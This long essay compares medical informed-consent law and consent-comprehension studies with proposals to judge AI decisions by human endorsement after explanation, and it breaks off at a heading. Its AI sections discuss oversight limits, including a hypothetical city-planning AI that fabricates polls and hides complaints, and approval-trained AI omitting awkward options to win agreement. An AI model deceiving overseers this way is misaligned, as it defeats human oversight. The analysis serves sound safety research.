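# Informed consent in medicine as a precedent for judging AI decisions by explanation and endorsement

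## What informed consent requires and what an endorsement standard for AI would require

Informed consent is a capable person's voluntary permission for a medical act, given after the person has learned and understood the relevant facts. It lets a patient decide whether an operation goes ahead, even though the surgeon knows far more about it. Several researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have considered a similar arrangement for systems that know more than the people who oversee them. Under such an endorsement standard, an AI decision counts as acceptable if people endorse it after hearing it explained. The AI explains the decision as a surgeon would, and the human judge takes the patient's role by choosing whether to endorse it. Medicine has used informed consent for decades, and its record gives some idea of what to expect from an endorsement standard for AI.

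### The parts of a consent conversation

A surgeon recommends that a woman with gallstones have her gallbladder taken out. He first checks that she is awake, has no fever that might confuse her, and understands him well enough to decide. He tells her what the operation involves, what it should do for her pain, and what can go wrong, including bleeding, infection and damage to the bile duct. He also tells her what may happen if she leaves the gallbladder alone. She asks how long she would be off work. Nobody hints that the surgeon will resent it if she refuses. She thinks it over, says yes, and they both sign a form.

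That conversation has five parts. The woman has decision-making capacity, which means she can understand, appreciate, reason about and communicate this particular choice. Disclosure is the surgeon's account of the operation, its risks and the alternatives. Understanding is what she takes away from that account, which may be less than he said and less than she thinks. Her answer is voluntary because nobody forced, threatened or tricked her into it. The last part is her decision, which counts as consent only if she could have refused.

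The American Medical Association's guidance follows much the same outline. Menon, Abba Omar and colleagues summarise it in *Lessons from Clinical Communications for Explainable AI* (2024): the physician explains the risks and benefits to a competent patient in language a middle-school pupil could follow, offers alternatives, invites questions and accepts a refusal. The paper adds that physicians are usually arguing for a treatment, and that their explanation of how they reached it may be partly a justification put together afterwards, because some of the diagnosis rested on intuition.

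The signed form records only the last part, the woman's agreement, and is weak evidence that she understood what she agreed to.

### How permission came to include information

Courts required doctors to get a patient's permission long before they required them to tell the patient much. In January 1908 Mary Schloendorff entered the New York Hospital with a stomach disorder, and a house physician found a lump. By her account, the doctors told her that they could not identify it without examining her under ether, and she agreed to the examination but told them not to operate. The night before, she repeatedly asked a nurse whether the nurse understood this, and the nurse said yes. The surgeons removed a tumour while Schloendorff was unconscious. She then developed gangrene in her left arm and lost some of her fingers.

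In the New York Court of Appeals' *Schloendorff v Society of N.Y. Hosp* (1914), Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that every adult of sound mind has "a right to determine what shall be done with his own body". He held that a surgeon who operates without consent commits an assault, except when the patient is unconscious and the operation cannot wait. He classed the wrong as trespass, not merely negligence, so it did not depend on the surgeons' skill. A patient's consent to ether for an examination also did not extend to ether for surgery.

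Schloendorff still lost, because she had sued the hospital and the court held that the surgeons were responsible for their own actions. The judges assumed her story was true only for the purposes of the appeal. Lombardo (2025), in *The Craze for Legal Proceedings*, concluded from the hospital's archive that it almost certainly was true. Officials who knew the facts fought her claim anyway, because the hospital had contested every malpractice suit as a matter of policy for more than thirty years.

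Cardozo's opinion in her case became the standard quotation on patients' rights, but it required little of doctors. *Defining Consent*, from Louisiana State University's law school, says consent historically meant only getting the patient's permission before starting treatment. It distinguishes this bare consent, which other courts had required before 1914, from informed consent. A surgeon could obtain bare consent by naming the operation without mentioning its dangers.

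The Nuremberg Code of 1947 required much more, though only in research. American judges wrote it into their judgment on German doctors who had experimented on prisoners. Its first article makes the subject's voluntary consent absolutely essential and sets conditions for it: legal capacity, a free choice without force, fraud or duress, and enough knowledge and comprehension of the experiment to reach an enlightened decision. The article also makes the people who run the experiment, rather than the subject, responsible for establishing the quality of the consent.

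American law on ordinary treatment began to address information about risk ten years later, in the case of another injured patient. Martin Salgo was 55 and had cramping legs, and his surgeon suspected a blockage in the abdominal aorta. The surgeon told him that his condition was serious and that the doctors wanted to study the aorta, which would require an anaesthetic and an injection of some material to locate the block. He did not explain all the procedure's possible consequences. Salgo woke the morning after the injection with his legs permanently paralysed. The medical witnesses agreed that this complication was rare.

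Salgo had consented by Cardozo's measure, since he knew that the doctors would inject something into his aorta, but he had apparently not heard about the risk. In *Salgo v. Leland Stanford etc. Bd. Trustees* (1957), Bray, writing for a California appeal court, threw out the damages (already cut by the trial judge from $250,000 to $213,355) because the trial judge had wrongly instructed the jury to infer negligence from the events themselves. The opinion mattered for its separate discussion of consent. LSU Law's *Informed Consent* quotes the view that this was the first time a court appeared to accept that a physician might be liable for withholding important information beyond the nature of the procedure. *Martin Salgo and the Dawn of Patient Autonomy* credits the same opinion with introducing the term "informed consent".

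Katz and Holder's *Informed Consent* describes the doctrine as judges' "groping efforts" to work out what physicians must tell patients about the alternatives, including the consequences of no treatment. These efforts went on for decades, mostly over how much a doctor has to disclose.

*The Belmont Report* (1979) based informed consent on the moral principle of respect for persons. A US national commission wrote it to set ethical principles for research on human subjects, and had to consider the nature and definition of informed consent, among other questions. *Protecting Human Research Participants*, Davidson College's guide to research ethics, still presents consent under respect for persons, with disclosure, comprehension and voluntariness as its three aspects.

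Of these requirements, understanding was the one courts were slowest to consider. Menon and colleagues credit the 1957 Salgo case with requiring it, though they wrongly place the case in the US Supreme Court. They also report that courts at first looked at what doctors disclosed and what doctors customarily disclosed, and paid little attention to what patients understood. That description fits the Salgo case better, since Salgo's complaint was about what the surgeon hadn't told him. Critics objected that the focus on disclosure left patients to make sense of consent forms by themselves. By the 1980s the professed aim had become shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient work toward a choice by discussing it.

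### Outputs that people cannot judge unaided

The corresponding problem in AI starts with how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's outputs and say which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences, and developers then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach to the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), explains that this method is appealing because rating an answer is usually quicker and cheaper than writing a good one. The paper compares this to the distinction in computer science between problems that are easy to solve and problems whose solutions are easy to check.

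All of this depends on raters who can tell a good output from a bad one, and for some outputs they cannot. Shah and colleagues give the examples of a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, and a machine-written contract several thousand pages long, which expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify. A rater who cannot check the contract can still say whether she likes it, and her answer enters the training data. Training then rewards the model for writing contracts that look right, whether or not they are. Shah and colleagues worry about, among other harms, confident answers that stand up to human scrutiny even though the AI "knows" they are false.

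Under an endorsement standard, a human rater judges an AI's output with the help of the AI's own explanation or a second AI's criticism. Published versions of the standard differ on what the explanation must contain and what the rater's approval must establish.

### Three versions of the standard

The most direct version is in Arbital's *Human arguments and AI control*, from the AI control blog by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF. Christiano defines an action as good to the extent that he would judge it good after hearing a detailed explanation of its advantages, disadvantages and alternatives. He compares this with a definition that relies on his judgment after "an extensive and idealized process of reflection". He finds the second definition useful as a concept. The first is the one a developer might be able to act on, and he thinks it is more promising for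 concrete proposals if anyone can make it work.

Developers would train AI systems to produce compelling explanations, so the judge would hear the most persuasive case available for each action, whether or not it was honest. Surgeons have biases too, but they don't rehearse on thousands of patients to find the wording that gets consent. For the definition to pick out the right actions, every good action must have at least one explanation that wins the judge's endorsement and no bad action can have any, which is a severe demand.

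Christiano expects that explanations able to meet the demand would have to teach the unfamiliar concepts they rely on and cover the evidence for and against a conclusion. They could come from more than one source. For example, one system could recommend an action while another looked for objections.

He suggests trying the idea on people first. The experimenter recruits a user with little knowledge or time, and experts in some difficult field, who are told to act as if they cared about neither the user nor the truth. The user can influence the experts only by setting their incentives. In the simplest arrangement, one expert makes a recommendation, a second argues against it, and the user rewards whichever expert was more persuasive. The experimenter then compares the user's answer with the one the experts would have given, or with an independent source of truth.

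Christiano argues that if users could get nearly the right answer despite a very wide gap in ability, developers could use this kind of explanation process to define the right action, at least for AI systems that resemble the experts. He leaves open whether users can. Human experts might also make the test too easy because they follow the norms of civil argument or are bad at deception. AI systems may also reason in ways less familiar than any expert's, which he expects to be a bigger difficulty than that gap.

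Abram Demski, who works on AI alignment theory, starts from permission rather than goodness. He imagines a household robot that acts only with its owner's informed consent. His definition, which he admits is rough, is that the human wants X and understands the consequences of the AI doing X. X is something like a probability distribution over the AI's possible plans, because nobody can approve every motor command in advance. The robot does nothing until it is confident that its owner has read the instruction booklet. When she asks for coffee, it can add cream without asking if it knows she likes it, because she can reasonably expect that from her request. An order she was forced to give does not count as consent.

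It is harder to settle how much of the future she has to understand. She can send the robot out for bananas without knowing how its walk will alter the weather years later. But Demski says the robot would need her separate consent if it chose its steps to cause hurricanes and, through them, an economic collapse.

He offered the robot as a possible alternative to value learning, in which an AI works out what people value and then pursues it. The robot does what its owner has knowingly agreed to, rather than whatever it calculates to be best for her. Respecting her autonomy includes letting her agree to something foolish. Demski concedes that the proposal avoids few of the difficulties of value learning. To tell whether she consents, the robot has to infer what she believes and wants, and people's beliefs and wants are messy.

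Shah and colleagues set the most demanding endorsement standard. They count an AI's behaviour as misaligned if the AI produces harmful outputs for reasons, in the system or its training, that the designers would not endorse. They argue that overseers could therefore rule out misalignment if they knew everything the AI "knew" when it produced its output and always judged correctly whether to endorse that output. They call this principle informed oversight.

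Both conditions are stronger than they first appear. What the AI "knew" includes any factor it could in principle predict, even if only a probe trained on its internal activations reveals it. Shah and colleagues compare this to the unconscious biases that affect a person's choices without her being able to report them. So an AI could explain itself sincerely and still fail condition (a). Condition (b) requires the overseers not only to agree but to be right every time.

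For practical work, Shah and colleagues set a slightly lower goal, which they call amplified oversight. For a single input and output, the feedback should be as good as a person could give if they understood all of the AI's reasons and had unlimited ability to reflect on the decision. This is close to the second, idealised Arbital definition. No real person has time for that much reflection, so the AI's help in finding and explaining flaws has to make up for it.

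Even perfect informed oversight would not catch everything. If an AI designed a new compound with destructive properties that it did not foresee, overseers who shared all of its knowledge would approve the design too. Shah and colleagues class such cases as mistakes and leave them to other safeguards, including staged deployment and keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes. They also do not know whether informed oversight will work in practice. They allow for possibilities ranging from current methods such as RLHF being largely sufficient to effective oversight of superhuman systems being impossible.

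Approval serves different purposes in these proposals. In Demski's, it is authorisation, which makes an act allowable whether or not it is the best one. In the other two, approval either defines the right action or rules out misalignment, so it has to serve as validation, or evidence that the decision is correct. Medical consent is authorisation, and whether it is also evidence that the treatment was right is a separate question.

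### The medical comparison so far

In describing the robot, Demski takes little from medicine beyond the phrase "informed consent". Menon and colleagues, a group that includes clinicians, sociologists and computer scientists, discuss the parallel with medicine at length and draw five lessons from it.

Menon and colleagues argue first that an explanation can have value in itself. Telling a patient why a doctor recommends something treats her as someone entitled to deliberate, even if she has few options, and they think people subject to AI systems deserve the same. They also argue that good explanations are selective. The American Medical Association tells physicians to judge how much a patient can absorb and tailor disclosure accordingly, and Menon and colleagues recommend different explanations for different audiences, with more detail where the stakes are higher.

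The third lesson is about rules and norms, where medicine is partly a warning. Everyone on the team had filled out a multi-page consent form at the dentist without reading it. Hospitals can use such forms mainly to protect themselves from liability. The main safeguard against this, so far as there is one, is a professional norm that doctors pass on in training. Website privacy policies have already become like the dentist's form. In an experiment that Menon and colleagues cite, researchers designed a policy on explanations alongside the AI models it would govern, and found that poor explanations could easily meet the letter of the policy.

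Fourth, ideas about what makes a good explanation change, so regulators should plan to revise their rules. Fifth, explanations affect how much people trust a whole field, and developers who explain themselves only after something has gone wrong will lose that trust.

Menon and colleagues do not treat medical consent as a model to copy. They note that it depends on a relationship between one doctor and one patient, so it suits explanations of individual decisions better than explanations of whole systems. Medicine also regulates itself through training, reputation and peer review, and computer science has no equivalent. They aim to improve explanations, and they never propose that a person's agreement should show that the AI was right.

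Two of the lessons that Menon and colleagues draw fit poorly with an endorsement standard for AI. If people deserve an explanation whether or not it improves the decision, then the fact that they received one is little evidence that the decision was good. And a doctor who tailors disclosure leaves things out on purpose, whereas informed oversight requires the overseers to know everything the AI knew. Menon and colleagues come closest to an endorsement standard when they advise regulators to ask for evidence that users understand the explanations, though they say the rules on consent have mostly informal ways to enforce understanding.

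Voluntariness and the power to refuse would also apply to an endorsement standard for AI, though with complications. Shah and colleagues describe an imaginary AI that helps plan a city. It persuades the planners to adopt its favourite layout, fabricates supporting polls and hides complaints because it believes residents would agree "if they knew better". The planners endorse the plan, but a doctor who obtained a patient's signature by these methods would not have consent.

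Refusal has to have an effect. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) discusses the European Union's AI Act, under which the human overseer of a high-risk system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. The paper connects such provisions to three conditions: the power to change what happens, the self-control to use that power, and enough access to information to use it well. An endorser without the power to change what happens could comment on the AI's decision but not block it.

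| Part of consent | In medicine | Counterpart in an endorsement standard | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | The patient can understand, appreciate, reason about and communicate this choice | The endorser can judge this kind of decision once somebody has explained it | For some AI decisions, perhaps no human can |
| Disclosure | The doctor describes the treatment, its risks and benefits, and the alternatives | The AI sets out advantages, disadvantages and alternatives or, under informed oversight, overseers learn everything that it knew | Doctors select what to tell; an AI may hold reasons that it cannot put into words |
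| Understanding | The patient grasps what may happen to her | The endorser grasps the consequences of the decision and the AI's reasons for it | A patient can consent without following the doctor's reasoning |
| Voluntariness | Nobody forces, threatens or deceives the patient | The endorser's approval does not come from deception or pressure | Developers may have trained the explainer to win approval |
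| Decision | The patient agrees or refuses, and the doctor abides by it | The endorser approves or rejects, and a rejection stops the action | The patient's yes gives permission; the endorser's yes may also have to show that the decision is correct |

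## Deciding what must be disclosed and which options are shown

Surgeons know far more about an operation than a patient could take in beforehand, so they always leave things out. Courts have argued for decades over who decides what surgeons may leave out. British courts now require doctors to mention the risks patients would want to know about, but let doctors decide which treatments count as options.

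### Three standards for how much to say

The oldest standard for disclosure is medical custom. English law took it from the 1957 case of John Bolam, who suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy after his doctors had not warned him of the risk. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. Lawyers call this the Bolam test or the professional practice test. *Core information sets for informed consent to surgical interventions* explains that the test treated disclosure as a professional skill, like diagnosis, and let the profession set the standard.

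Under the Bolam test, a doctor could properly leave a risk unmentioned if other respectable doctors would have done the same. Amy Sidaway lost on this ground in the House of Lords in 1985. An operation on her spine had left her severely disabled, and her surgeon had apparently not mentioned a risk, under 1%, of damage to the spinal cord. Other responsible neurosurgeons would not have mentioned it either. Lord Scarman agreed that she should lose on the evidence but rejected the Bolam test for disclosure. He thought doctors should ordinarily warn patients of material risks.

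An American court had reached that view thirteen years earlier. Jerry Canterbury was paralyzed below the waist after a back operation by the neurosurgeon William Spence and a fall from his hospital bed. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), Judge Spottswood Robinson held that a doctor must disclose what a reasonable person in the patient's position would want to know when deciding. Patients who sued therefore no longer needed a doctor to testify about what doctors customarily disclosed, which mattered because few doctors would testify against a colleague.

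At a second trial, Spence acknowledged that he had warned only of possible "weakness". He had not been more specific because he did not want to discourage Canterbury from having the operation. The jury found for Spence anyway. Roughly half of American states still judge disclosure by medical custom.

A real patient can have unusual reasons to care about a risk that the hypothetical reasonable patient might ignore. Maree Whitaker, who was almost blind in one eye, kept asking her surgeon what could go wrong if he operated on it. He did not tell her about a roughly 1 in 14,000 chance of losing the sight in her good eye, and she lost it. Most people might ignore odds like that, but Whitaker had only one working eye. In *Rogers v Whitaker* (1992), the High Court of Australia held that a risk is also material if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would think it significant.

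The UK Supreme Court adopted both patient standards in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery was diabetic and small, and she was expecting a large baby. Her doctor did not tell her that diabetic women have a 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders cannot pass through the pelvis. According to the court's later judgment in *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), which built on *Montgomery*, the doctor withheld this because she thought Montgomery would ask for a caesarean if she knew, and she believed that caesareans were not in mothers' interests. The baby's shoulders got stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities.

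Montgomery won because the court no longer applied the Bolam test to the disclosure of risks. It reasoned that identifying the risks takes medical skill, but deciding whether to run them depends partly on what the patient wants from her life, and a doctor has no special expertise in that. The judges also thought that the Bolam test would excuse differences between doctors that came from how much respect each doctor thought patients deserved rather than from medical science.

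There is no fixed percentage above which a risk becomes material. The Court of Appeal in *Duce v Worcestershire Acute Hospitals NHS Trust* (2018) listed factors that could matter: the odds of the risk occurring, its nature, its effect on the patient's life, how much she values the expected benefit, and the alternatives with their own risks. A doctor therefore has to learn something about the patient before deciding what to disclose.

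Jackson (2021), in *Challenging the Comparison in Montgomery Between Patients and ‘Consumers Exercising Choices’*, quotes guidance from the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates British doctors, telling them to ask questions that bring out what matters to the patient. She also reports a survey for the GMC in which doctors from many specialisms said that neither they nor the National Health Service (NHS) could spare the time for individual conversations of this kind.

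### Who decides what counts as an option

The duty in *Montgomery* also covers "any reasonable alternative or variant treatments". The judges did not say who decides whether an alternative is reasonable, and Neil McCulloch's family brought that question to the Supreme Court eight years later.

McCulloch was 39 when he went into Forth Valley Royal Hospital in March 2012 with severe chest pain and vomiting. Tests fitted a diagnosis of pericarditis, inflammation of the sac around the heart, and showed fluid in the sac. He spent time in intensive care, improved, went home, and came back by ambulance two days later. On 3 April Dr Labinjoh, a consultant cardiologist, interpreted his latest heart scan and visited him on the ward, where he told her he had no chest pain. She thought the diagnosis was unclear and did not consider an anti-inflammatory drug such as ibuprofen appropriate, so she did not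 discuss one with him. He went home on 6 April. The next day he had a cardiac arrest and died, because fluid around his heart had stopped it from filling properly.

McCulloch's family argued that Labinjoh should have told him about the drugs, that he would have taken them, and that they would have saved him. The medical experts disagreed about whether the drugs were worth giving. Dr Flapan, for the family, said that cardiologists usually prescribed them even to a patient without pain, because less inflammation would mean less fluid. Dr Bloomfield, for the health board, saw no benefit for a patient without pain and thought McCulloch's stomach trouble was a reason not to prescribe them. The trial judge found neither view unreasonable.

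Once both views counted as reasonable, the outcome depended on the legal test. Under the professional practice test, Labinjoh needed the support of only one responsible body of opinion, and Bloomfield's evidence showed that she had it. The UK Supreme Court held unanimously that this was the right test for deciding which alternatives were reasonable.

The judges imagined a condition with ten possible treatments, each supported by a responsible body of medical opinion. A doctor decides that only four of them are reasonable for her patient, and a responsible body of opinion supports her decision. She must tell the patient about all four, including their advantages, disadvantages and material risks. If doing nothing is also reasonable, she must mention that too. She need not mention the other six treatments. Another doctor could lawfully present the same patient with a different set of options.

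One of the court's reasons was that the family's approach would create a conflict in the doctor's role, because she would have to tell the patient about an alternative that she, with professional support, did not think reasonable. The judges borrowed an example from an earlier Scottish case, in which a common drug is dangerous for one patient because of another condition. The example is not very good, because Robert Weir, the family's lawyer, wanted a court to decide what was reasonable, and it is hard to imagine a court choosing the dangerous drug. Labinjoh had also managed to discuss an option with McCulloch that she did not consider reasonable, which was draining the fluid with a needle. He already knew about it from his first admission, and she advised him against it.

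The judges' stronger argument was that going through the risks of every possible treatment could overload patients and leave them making worse decisions. The British Medical Association, the doctors' trade union, had told the judges that too much information may be as unhelpful as too little. Someone has to shorten the list of treatments, and the doctor is already there with the patient to do it.

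The judges also worried about complexity and defensive medicine. Under Weir's test, a doctor would have to consider what a reasonable patient might want, what this patient might want, and what other doctors might recommend. A court could then disagree with her years later, knowing how the case had turned out. The judges feared that doctors would protect themselves by listing every option, however unsuitable.

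Weir replied that if doctors filter the options, patients choose only among treatments that have already passed the doctor's value judgments, and how much they hear depends on which doctor they see. Academic critics have made much the same complaint. Hobson, in *Still No(,) More Bolam Please*, calls the court's version of the Bolam test "overly deferential". *Back to the future* argues that the law took "a wrong turn", and *Disappointingly clinical* warns that the decision could undo much of the progress that *Montgomery* made.

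Other lawyers think the result is defensible, including Tan (2024) in *Medical negligence and disclosure of alternative treatments*, though he criticises the judges for citing no academic writing or foreign cases. He quotes another scholar, Amirthalingam, who says that respecting a patient's autonomy does not mean giving her freedom of choice. Tan also points out that Singapore's highest court read *Montgomery* the other way in 2017, so that patients' wishes determined which alternatives, as well as which risks, doctors had to disclose. Singapore's parliament has since replaced that test with one that again relies largely on the opinion of a doctor's peers.

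The court could have taken a middle course and required a doctor to mention an alternative when she knew that a responsible body of colleagues would recommend it, even if she would not. In McCulloch's case, it might have taken a minute to say that some cardiologists would give him ibuprofen and explain why she wouldn't. The judges considered this rule and rejected it, again because of complexity and the conflict in the doctor's role. It would take longer with ten treatments, but it would have dealt with the critics' main complaint without making doctors list options that no sensible person would choose.

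The right to refuse does not help a patient whose doctor has left out an option. Although McCulloch could have refused anything Labinjoh proposed, he could not ask for a treatment if he did not know that other cardiologists would have offered it.

### Keeping quiet for the patient's own good

Under therapeutic privilege, a doctor may withhold even a material risk if disclosing it would seriously harm the patient, for instance by making a very frightened person ill or unable to decide. Therapeutic privilege leaves this choice to the doctor, but patients can also choose for themselves not to hear the details.

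The privilege is easy to overuse because most bad news upsets people and the doctor judges how much upset is too much. Robinson recognised in *Canterbury* that a loose version could eliminate the duty to disclose. He refused to let doctors use it to withhold information because the patient might otherwise refuse treatment they think necessary. The judges in *Montgomery* set the same limit.

Dr. Spence and Montgomery's doctor both kept quiet for roughly that reason. Spence feared that Canterbury would decline the operation, and Montgomery's doctor expected her to request a caesarean. They may well have meant it kindly, but the facts they left out were highly material because they were the ones each doctor thought most likely to change the patient's decision.

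### Whether the missing fact would have changed the answer

A patient who proves that her doctor withheld a material risk usually still has to prove that a warning would have changed her decision. Mrs Duce, the patient in the 2018 case, developed severe permanent pain after a hysterectomy. She lost partly because the trial judge found that she would have had the operation even with a warning, and partly because gynaecologists in 2008 did not understand the risk well enough to have a duty to warn her about it.

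It is hard to know what a patient would have chosen. Injured patients already know that the treatment harmed them, and few will testify that they would have accepted the risk anyway. Robinson therefore did not want juries to rely on the patient's own account. Under *Canterbury*, juries consider what a prudent person in the patient's position would have decided.

The Oklahoma Supreme Court rejected that solution in *Scott v. Bradford* (1979). Norma Jo Scott had a hysterectomy for fibroid tumours. Afterwards urine leaked through an abnormal opening in her bladder, and she needed more surgery to repair it. She said she would have refused the hysterectomy if she had known the risks. The judges thought a reasonable-person test took back part of the right that *Canterbury* had given, because a patient who would have refused for her own reasons gets nothing if a reasonable person would have agreed.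 They decided that the test should be what the patient herself would have done. The ruling did not help Scott, because the jury had found for her doctor and the judges applied the new rule only to future cases.

Canada's Supreme Court adopted a compromise in *Reibl v Hughes* (1980). John Reibl, 44, had a stroke during or just after an operation to clear an artery in his neck, and it paralysed one side of his body. His surgeon had not properly explained this risk. The operation was not urgent, and Reibl was about a year and a half away from qualifying for retirement benefits. The court considered what a reasonable person in his position, including his pension situation, would have done. It concluded that such a person would probably not have had the operation at that time.

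Judges can disagree about what a patient would have chosen, even when they have the same evidence. The Scottish courts decided that Montgomery would not have had a caesarean if her doctor had told her about the risk of shoulder dystocia. The Supreme Court decided that she probably would have. Her doctor had withheld the risk because she expected Montgomery to choose a caesarean if she knew about it, which made it hard to argue that the information would have changed nothing.

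### What changed after *Montgomery*

Lawyers responded quickly to the ruling. *The effect of the Montgomery judgment on settled claims* (Wald, Bestwick and Kelly, 2020) covers claims that the NHS settled between 2005 and 2019. Before the ruling, the number of claims settled each year for failure to inform patients grew by 9.8 a year. Afterwards it grew by 39.5 a year, about four times as fast. Growth in claims for other causes barely changed, from 334 a year before the ruling to 318 after.

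The steepest change was in cases that added failure to inform to a different main complaint. The yearly increase in these rose from 1.9 to 18.3 cases, and Wald and his co-authors suspect that lawyers were using *Montgomery* to strengthen weak cases. According to Queen Mary University of London's *Sharp rise in NHS negligence claims for lack of informed consent*, the yearly cost of settling claims about failure to inform rose from £28 million in 2015 to £62 million in 2019. Wald complains there that what is material may depend on a patient's lifestyle and hobbies, which doctors may never hear about. *The conundrums of the reasonable patient standard in English medical law* likewise argues that the test exposes doctors to arbitrary legal risk.

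General surgery shows a similar pattern. Sebastian, Wyld and Morgan (2023), in *Examining the variation in consent in general surgery*, found that consent accounted for 3.61% of claims in 2011–2015 and 7.91% in 2016–2020. The number of consent claims rose by about 43%, from 201 to 287, but their share more than doubled partly because the total number of claims fell.

None of this shows whether doctors began telling patients more or less. It had become easier to sue doctors for not disclosing information, and because medical claims often take years to settle, many of the early ones probably concerned conversations from before the ruling.

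Hospital records give more direct evidence of what surgeons discuss with patients. In *Chronic groin pain following open inguinal hernia repair*, Sivarajah, Farquharson and colleagues (2020) compared the first 50 patients who had this common operation at an English hospital trust in 2009 with the first 50 in 2019. They checked letters, notes and consent forms for any discussion of chronic pain, and found it recorded for 54% of patients in 2009 and 96% in 2019.

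In 2019, 92% of patients had one of those discussions on the day of surgery, and only 18% had one at their first consultation, up from 4%. By the day of surgery, a patient has usually arranged time off work and fasted, and the operating theatre is ready. Sivarajah and colleagues think the late timing could invalidate the consent. One surgeon whom Sebastian and colleagues interviewed said she hated taking consent on the day because unsure patients did not feel able to say no once everything was ready.

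It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from *Montgomery*, because the comparison covers ten years at one trust and surgeons could have changed their habits for other reasons. Probert, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Chronic Pain as a Complication in Open Inguinal Hernia Repair*, compared cases at another English hospital from 2015, the year of the ruling, and 2019. The share of consent forms that mentioned chronic pain barely changed, from 60.7% of 163 cases to 62.5% of 56. Clinic letters from before the operation mentioned it in 21% of cases in 2015 and 28% in 2019. Yet Probert and colleagues cite estimates that 30–40% of patients have pain lasting more than three months, so the risk is hard to dismiss as immaterial.

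Sebastian and colleagues interviewed twelve surgeons, and not all of them were fully aware of the ruling. They disagreed about which risks to mention. A junior doctor went through more or less everything, up to the worst case, while a consultant would not mention a risk of 0.05%. A registrar listed death on every consent form because most of the operations used general anaesthetic. The consultant thought that anyone who warned a young person with appendicitis about death perhaps shouldn't be a surgeon.

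Another consultant said that surgeons warn gallbladder surgery patients about possible damage to the bile duct, but do not tell them that people who suffer it die earlier. A consent form can therefore list the right risk and still omit what a patient would most want to know about it.

### When an AI makes the selection

Nobody can take in everything an AI knows about a contract several thousand pages long, so some selection is unavoidable in practice, even though informed oversight requires overseers to know everything the AI knew. An endorsement standard therefore needs its own rule about what is material, and someone has to apply it. The AI is best placed to do so, because it may be the only party that knows which options it passed over. Judging by the medical evidence, this selection is likely to be a weak point.

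Even under *McCulloch*, a doctor's selection of options has an outside check. Labinjoh's opinion prevailed because Bloomfield could defend it in court, and the judge could have rejected his defence as illogical. An AI that knows more than any person has no human colleagues who could assess its selection as Bloomfield assessed Labinjoh's. Other AI systems might be able to, but if developers trained them on similar data in similar ways, they may leave out the same options, so their agreement would be weak support for the selection.

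The omissions are also unlikely to be random. Spence left out the word "paralysis" because he wanted consent. If developers train an AI on human approval, they reward it for explanations that secure agreement, and leaving out an awkward alternative can do that. Omissions should therefore be most common where the missing fact would have led people to withhold approval. Checking an explanation for accuracy would not find these omissions, because everything it states can be true.

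Suppose an AI presents four plans out of ten and a person endorses one of them. Her endorsement may be enough to authorise the plan, just as a patient's consent can be valid when she has heard about only four treatments. But it isn't evidence that the plan is better than the six she never saw. If her endorsement also has to show that the decision is good, someone must look for the six missing plans. Christiano's arrangement of opposed experts could help if the second expert is rewarded for naming a good option that the first left out.

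Requiring longer explanations might not help much. The threat of blame could push an AI towards listing everything, as the judges in *McCulloch* feared doctors would. A rule that counted disclosures but ignored their timing could also produce the hernia result, with the important risk disclosed only when everyone is ready to proceed.

A court could not rerun Montgomery's pregnancy to see what she would have chosen if told of the risk, but a developer can show the same AI decision to two groups of people and include the missing option for only one group. If the two groups' answers differ much, the omission was material. The developer can only test omissions that someone has already found.

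## Explaining the decision: how much patients understand

A doctor can mention every material risk and still leave the patient with the wrong idea of what she has agreed to. For more than forty years, researchers have asked people who consented what they thought they were consenting to, and have often found poor understanding. Patients forget side effects, and many are also mistaken about what the treatment is supposed to do for them.

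### What people know when tested

Most of this testing has taken place in clinical trials, where participants need to understand some things that ordinary patients don't need to. In a randomised trial, researchers assign treatments at random. Some participants may get a placebo, a treatment with no active ingredient, and in a blinded trial they don't know whether they are getting it.

Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021), in *The reality of informed consent*, reviewed 14 studies, ranging in size from 29 British parents to 1,835 adults in Botswana. They included only studies that tested knowledge with a questionnaire, excluding those that only asked people whether they felt well informed. They suspect that ordinary patients understand even less than trial participants, because doctors usually explain trials more carefully, but they found little research on ordinary care.

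Two larger reviews averaged results across studies. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) combined 103 studies. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) updated it with research published up to April 2023, covering about 22,000 participants.

| What participants should know | Pietrzykowski and Smilowska: lowest and highest result | Tam and colleagues: average | Wu and colleagues: average |
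|---|---|---|---|
| Taking part is voluntary | 54–96% | 74.7% | 67.3% |
| They may withdraw at any time | 63–100% | 75.8% | 48–72%, depending on the group of countries |
| Chance decides who gets which treatment | 10–96% | 52.1% | 39.4% |
| Some participants may get a placebo | 13–87% | 53.3% | 4.8% (doubtful) |
| The risks and side effects | 7–100% | 67.0% | 49–66%, depending on the group of countries |

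People generally understand their rights better than they understand how the trial works. About three-quarters know that they may leave, but only about half know that their treatment will be assigned at random. Even their understanding of their rights is weaker than the averages suggest. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska cite a malaria vaccine study in Mali in which 85% of urban participants understood that taking part was voluntary, compared with 21% of rural participants. In an American arthritis trial, 10% of participants thought their own doctor would mind if they dropped out.

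The 4.8% figure for placebo is hard to believe. When Wu and colleagues grouped the studies by how developed the country was, the placebo figures were 24.9%, 43.4% and 64%, and the average across all the studies should fall between the lowest and highest of these. Their overall figure for randomisation is also lower than that for any of the three groups. The earlier estimates, a little over half for both items, are probably more reliable.

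Naming a risk is also different from recognising one on a questionnaire. In the analysis by Tam and colleagues, 67.0% of participants understood the risks, but only 54.9% could name one. Wu and colleagues put the latter share at 43.4%.

Tam and colleagues expected progress over the thirty years their studies covered, but found none on any item. Perhaps trials have become more complicated as fast as explanations have improved, or researchers have not tried very hard to improve their explanations. They also acknowledge that their analysis may have been too weak to detect a modest gain.

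### Feeling informed

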